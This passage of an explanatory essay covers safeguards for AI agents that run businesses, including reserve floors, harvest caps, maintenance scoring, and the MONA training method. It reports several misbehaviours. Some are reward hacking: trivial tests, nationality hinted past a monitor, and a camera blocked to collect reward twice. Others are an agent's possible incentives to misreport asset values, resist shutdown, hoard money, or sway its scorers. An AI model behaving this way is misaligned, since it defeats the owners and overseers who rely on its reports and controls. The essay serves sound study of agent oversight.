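Andon Labs has worked roughly this way. Its founders signed Andon Market's three-year lease themselves. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that when an employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts, Luna issued warnings and then recommended dismissal, but people reviewed the decision and carried it out.

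Project Vend shows why people should be responsible for long contracts. A customer asked about buying a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. The chief executive agent drew up terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, with one side paying the other if the market price differed. If the price had risen to $0.80, the shop would have owed only $60. But a 1958 US law bans such contracts, and neither agent realised this until an employee told them.

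Requiring approval for an agent's decisions gives an owner little protection if the reviewer shares the agent's faults, as the AI chief executive in Project Vend did. A person may be a better reviewer. In the inventory study by Baek and colleagues, people who approved each order did better than people who gave only occasional guidance. But human review takes time, so an owner should reserve it for decisions that are hard to undo.

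An agent that manages money should have a reserve floor, a fixed cash balance below which the software stops new spending and calls the owner. The floor has to cover losses for as long as it takes to find new money or close the business. Andon Market used up $40,000 in five months, or $8,000 a month. If its owners needed three months to act, the floor would be $24,000. At the same rate of loss, the shop would reach the floor after another four and a half months, long before the lease ended. The software has to enforce the floor because an agent can announce a sound rule and then drop it, as the shopkeeper did with discount codes.

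Limiting how much of an asset an agent can draw down at once can turn a permanent mistake into a temporary one. In the lake with a single harvester, an agent that usually takes 50 tons destroys the stock if it once takes all 100. If the software rejects any catch above 60 tons and the agent takes 60 instead, the remaining 40 tons grow to 80. The agent can then take 30, leave 50 and have a full lake again the month after. It catches 10 tons more than usual in the first month and 20 tons less in the second, so the mistake reduces its total catch by 10 tons instead of destroying the fishery.

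A review of an agent's decision has to come after the effects become visible and before they are too expensive to repair. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, the produce wholesaler's customers cut their orders weeks after receiving less than they had ordered, so a review after one week would have shown only the money saved by delivering less.

These limits also have drawbacks, because cash in a reserve can't pay for growth, and a cap on harvests or spending will sometimes block a good decision. An owner can loosen them as the agent builds up a record, but only for the kind of decision that the record covers, since a year of sensible drink prices is weak evidence of how the agent would handle a lease.

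### Maintenance under two scores

Reviewing an agent only on its profit since the last review can make it short-sighted. Suppose an agent manages a bakery that has ovens worth $200,000 and earns $50,000 a quarter before maintenance. Maintenance costs $10,000 a quarter and keeps the ovens in their current condition. Skipping it raises the quarter's profit from $40,000 to $50,000, but the ovens lose $15,000 in value, which is also what it would cost to restore them.

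| Per quarter | Maintain the ovens | Skip maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings before maintenance | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Maintenance | −$10,000 | $0 |
| **Score 1: profit** | **$40,000** | **$50,000** |
| Change in the value of the ovens | $0 | −$15,000 |
| **Score 2: profit plus change in value** | **$40,000** | **$35,000** |

Under the profit score, an agent that skips maintenance reports $10,000 more profit every quarter. After a year it has reported $200,000 instead of $160,000, but the owner must spend $60,000 to restore the ovens and ends up $20,000 worse off than with maintenance. Even an agent that is patient and good at planning could do this. If only each quarter's profit counts, every quarter is effectively the last round, and using up the ovens is the correct end-game strategy.

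Counting the ovens' value reverses the ranking without asking the agent to think beyond the quarter, but somebody has to measure that value properly. Ordinary accounts often write off equipment by a fixed amount each year regardless of its condition. They would subtract the same sum whether or not the agent maintained the ovens, so skipping maintenance would still look $10,000 better. An inspection that finds only half the damage would also favor neglect, because it would record a loss of $7,500 and give the neglectful agent a score of $42,500. In this example, the inspector has to find more than two thirds of the damage for maintenance to score higher.

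The agent also shouldn't set the ovens' value itself, because it could then raise its score by reporting that neglected ovens are in good condition. The same method works for a lake, where the score can include the fish left at the review date, and for a shop, where it can include the stock that will still sell.

### Why some researchers want short-sighted agents

Some researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, see short-sightedness as a possible safeguard. The Alignment Forum, a website for this research, describes a perfectly myopic (short-sighted) agent as one that would work only on the current task, without trying to influence future outcomes.

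The Bellman equation includes the value of the next state, which gives an agent that harvests fish a reason to leave some in the water. One argument against giving agents long-term responsibilities is that the same term can also give an agent a reason to collect more money than its task needs, to avoid being switched off, or to interfere with whoever will score its work next month. Setting the discount factor to 0 removes these reasons, but it also removes the reason to leave fish in the water.

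In *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tried to keep the safety of short-sighted optimization without losing foresight. They wanted to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. They focused on hacks that take several steps, because an early step can look harmless and people may not understand the whole plan.

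Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action with the highest

R(s, a) + δ · E[V(s′)]

so later rewards reinforce the early steps that led to them. MONA removes the second term and puts an overseer's judgement in its place:

R(s, a) + A(s, a)

Here A is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer gives it without seeing how the action turns out. In the bakery, maintaining the ovens has an immediate reward of −$10,000. If the overseer values the later benefit at $15,000, the total is $5,000, so the agent learns to maintain the ovens even though later rewards don't count in its training.

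Suppose the agent could arrange this quarter for a careless inspector to take over next quarter. Under ordinary training, the higher scores that followed would reinforce that choice. Under MONA, those later scores don't affect how the choice is reinforced, so the agent would learn to make it only if the overseer approved. Farquhar and colleagues prove a version of this result, in which a MONA agent has an incentive to control the current state and rewards but not later ones. The agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about its current action.

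They compared the two kinds of training in three small settings:

- **Writing code.** Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, which earned a reward for passing them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests and higher on a separate set of thorough ones.
- **Judging loans.** The model rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality and then decided from the rewritten text. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through a more or less favourable tone, and a monitor did not catch it. With MONA, nationality did not affect its decisions.
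- **Pushing boxes.** A simple program earned a reward for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the task when it saw this happen. With a long enough horizon, the program learned to block the camera with one box and collect the reward twice. With MONA it pushed in one box, as intended.

The approval must not depend on what actually happens later. In the loan task, the researchers tried basing it on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model made from the rewritten text. The hidden hints came back, because they now raised the approval.

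#### What MONA costs

A MONA agent will almost by definition collect less measured reward than an ordinary one. In the coding test this was no real loss, since the extra reward came from easy tests. The real drawback is losing good plans that no overseer would recognise in advance. For example, Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would be unlikely to produce Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that expert players first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant.

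Flawed approval can also hurt performance on ordinary tasks. In the box test, when the researchers added random errors to the approval, the program needed a longer horizon to do well. Approving of the wrong things would also do harm, as rewarding the restocking of single items did in the study by Bansal and colleagues.

For a lake or an oven, the loss in performance should be small because an overseer can calculate how much to leave or repair. It would be larger in a new market, where nobody can predict which investment will be profitable. Farquhar and colleagues did not test MONA on managing resources. They developed it for future agents whose plans people can no longer check, and they don't recommend it for current systems, where they would improve monitoring first. A compromise is to train the agent on rewards over a few steps and use approval for everything after that. In the box test,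 a longer horizon tended to improve performance but also made the hack more common.

MONA does not stop hacks that need only one step, such as a program that contains the expected answers. It also can't guarantee that the agent has no long-term aims. Farquhar and colleagues cite the researcher Richard Ngo, who questions myopic training because a model may learn to pursue goals of its own while it works, even if training never rewarded this.

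The short-sighted agents in the earlier sections don't have the safety that these researchers want either. MONA removes the training incentive to influence the future, whereas an agent that plans only a few steps ahead may still aim for a good result in a year and fail to work out how to get it. Better planning would make such an agent more useful but could also make it better at gaining influence. An owner who adds a planner therefore needs the spending limits and outside inspections more than before.

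The bakery's second score is close to MONA. It keeps the agent's horizon at one quarter, but unlike MONA, it measures the ovens after the agent has acted, so the agent can gain by hiding damage before the inspection. Under MONA, the overseer would judge the maintenance plan before anyone knew the result. The agent would have no reason to deceive a later inspector, but the owner would depend on the overseer's forecast of what the ovens need. The owner could reward the agent based on the forecast and still inspect the ovens, using the inspection results to check the overseer but not to train the agent.
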